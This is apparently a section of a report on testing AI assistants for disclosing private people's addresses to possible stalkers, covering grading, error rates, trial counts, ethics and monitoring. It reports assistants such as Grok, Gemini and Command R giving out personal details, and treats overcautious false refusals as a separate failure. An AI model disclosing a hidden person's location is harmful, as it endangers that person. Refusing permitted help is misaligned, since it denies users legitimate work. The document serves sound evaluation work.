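Testers should judge the whole answer, including its links and any follow-up questions. If the assistant withholds an address but links to the profile that contains it, they should count that as a disclosure. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) has a useful separate label for answers that refuse part of a request but still give hints or risky details. It also grades severity from none to critical. Its critical grade covers items such as medical records and financial credentials but doesn't list home addresses,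 so a test of location requests needs its own severity scale. For a woman in hiding, her address may be the most dangerous fact to disclose, and her workplace should also rank near the top.

A warning shouldn't improve the score of an answer that discloses an address, because a stalker can ignore the warning and use the address. Lyu and colleagues report that Claude failed on 3.4 per cent of prompts when they counted answers that combined a warning with the requested text as failures, but on 0.7 per cent when they left those answers out.

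NYU's *AI advice in the real world* centres evaluation on the question "What happens if the user actually follows this advice?" Testers can ask the same question about referrals. The Salvation Army, for example, would turn away a user looking for an old friend. Testers should check that the suggested service exists, accepts that kind of case and has someone who can protect the person being sought.

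Software can search an answer for a known address, but it may miss a description of the building. A second model can help judge less obvious cases if people check a sample of its verdicts. Gupta and colleagues found that two judges, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, agreed on 97.4 per cent of 538 examples. This is reassuring, but two models from one company may make the same mistakes.

Experts disagree too. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, two raters scored the same 30 answers, and their agreement on safety was 0.73, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Testers should therefore have at least two people score the difficult answers and publish how often they disagreed.

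### Keeping the error rates separate

The results should include at least three rates, each with its own denominator.

| Rate | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful disclosure | Conversations in which the assistant reveals a detail that the policy withholds | All conversations in which the policy withholds that detail |
| False refusal | Conversations in which the assistant withholds help that the policy allows | All conversations in which the policy allows that help |
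| Wrong identity | Answers that give details of somebody else | All answers that give details of anyone |

A single safety score would hide the trade-off between the first two. An assistant can reduce its harmful disclosures simply by refusing more often.

The denominators matter because some assistants rarely use their tools. Command R, which Gupta and colleagues tested, used a tool in only 11 per cent of harmful requests, but it did something forbidden every time. It also used tools in only 40 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 83 per cent for a Llama model. Its failure rate over all harmful requests was therefore low partly because it used tools less often in general. An assistant that rarely searches could look safe for the same reason until an update makes it search more.

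Outdated addresses need a separate count, because they endanger the current tenant instead of Helen.

### How many trials are enough?

An assistant with a true disclosure rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of disclosing nothing in 300 independent trials. A test with no disclosures is therefore still compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 disclosures in a million similar requests.

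The same reasoning works for any number of trials. If the true rate is q, the chance of no disclosures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit of

q ≈ 3/n

so testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a disclosure to bring the limit down to 0.1 per cent.

Trials about the same person are not fully independent. Ten differently worded requests about each of 30 people make 300 trials, but if the assistant withholds a woman's address in response to the first wording, it will probably withhold it in response to the other nine. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers about the same person, the 300 trials provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent. Gupta and colleagues allowed for this by treating each model's 384 sets of harmful requests as 128 clusters when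 they calculated their margins of error. For location requests, adding people usually helps more than adding wordings.

False refusals are probably more common, so estimating their rate takes fewer trials. If the true rate is 20 per cent, about 250 independent requests are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points.

Matched sets can detect a difference efficiently because each person serves as their own comparison. Suppose testers ask the assistant to find each of 300 people in two contexts, and it treats 260 of them the same way in both. In 30 of the other 40 cases, it gives the work email address only to the harmless requester, and in the remaining 10 it gives the address only to the alarming one. If context made no difference, a split that uneven would occur in about two of every thousand tests. The assistant is responding to context, although it gave 10 addresses to the wrong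 requester.

### Ethics approval and specialist review

An ethics committee should approve the test before anyone searches for a volunteer. Volunteers need to know that the assistant may find things they had forgotten or never knew were public. They should be able to withdraw and have their results deleted. Testers should tell them first what the assistant found and help them remove it. Testers should use accounts whose terms prevent the developer from training on the conversations, as Prakash and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Claude.

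Those researchers obtained ethics approval for their survey of survivors, avoided language that might distress the participants and showed them only answers that the team had checked. They also met regularly to talk about how reading accounts of abuse affected them. People who write stalkers' messages for a test will need the same support.

Specialists in stalking should review the scripts before the test, because they may recognize from real cases a context that seems harmless to an engineer. The survivor study's team included two people with formal training in supporting victims of partner abuse, but it acknowledges that it did not ask practitioners or survivors to validate its criteria. People who trace relatives or serve court papers should also review the scripts, since stalking specialists may not know which refusals would make honest work impossible.

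Testers should publish the design, the expected answers and the rates, but not the volunteers' details or any wording that reliably produces addresses. *PeopleSearchBench* (2026), which compares AI platforms that search for people by professional information, publishes only aggregate scores, not individual records. Lyu and colleagues likewise withheld the harmful texts that their prompts produced. Keeping some scripts secret also keeps the test useful, because a developer who has every script can train a model to pass. An independent group could hold those scripts and let approved researchers use them.

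### Checking for unequal treatment

An assistant can have acceptable average error rates and still treat some requesters unfairly. Testers should repeat the same requests with different names, dialects, levels of English and stated sexes, none of which should affect the answer. Each language needs separate tests because Lyu and colleagues found large differences between languages in their apology experiment.

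Testers need many requests to detect small differences. If an assistant wrongly refuses 10 per cent of requests in one group and 15 per cent in another, testers need nearly 700 independent requests in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. A test with 50 requests per group that finds no significant difference is very weak evidence of fairness.

Testers need to run the same check on the people being sought. An assistant might confuse people with common surnames more often, or disclose addresses in one country more readily because more addresses there are online. Some differences will come from the records rather than the model. To separate the two, testers can invent two people and give them identical sets of pages, changing only the name.

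### Monitoring after release

A test result applies to one version of the model, one set of instructions and one search index. The company should repeat the test whenever any of these changes, and at regular intervals in between, because new pages appear online every day. Reports should give the date and the exact version, which neither Dupré nor Novak provided. Without them, nobody can tell whether Grok's different behaviour in December and May came from an update.

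Regular tests can build stronger evidence. If a company runs 300 independent trials a week and finds no disclosures for a year, the upper limit on the true disclosure rate falls to about 0.02 per cent. This assumes that the rate stayed the same all year, so the company should start counting again after a major update.

The company should also decide in advance when to switch off searches for private individuals. One confirmed disclosure of a hidden test person's home address would be a reasonable trigger, since real people may also have been exposed by then. A rise in false refusals should lead to a review too, or the company will have a reason to fix only wrongful disclosures.

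Tests can't catch every failure, so the company also needs reports from outside. Novak recounts one of Guo's cases, in which an Israeli software developer began getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. The calls alerted him, but Helen Marsh would have no such warning, and if she suspected an assistant, she might not know which company to contact. Police officers and victim advocates should therefore have a direct way to report suspected disclosures, and the company should be able to check its logs without asking the victim to prove what somebody else typed.

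Public incident databases can help people learn about problems that a company doesn't announce. OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* lists Grok's disclosures as an incident that caused actual harm, based on news articles from December 2025. But those articles followed Futurism's test, and the entry probably wouldn't exist if the reporters hadn't tried those 33 names.
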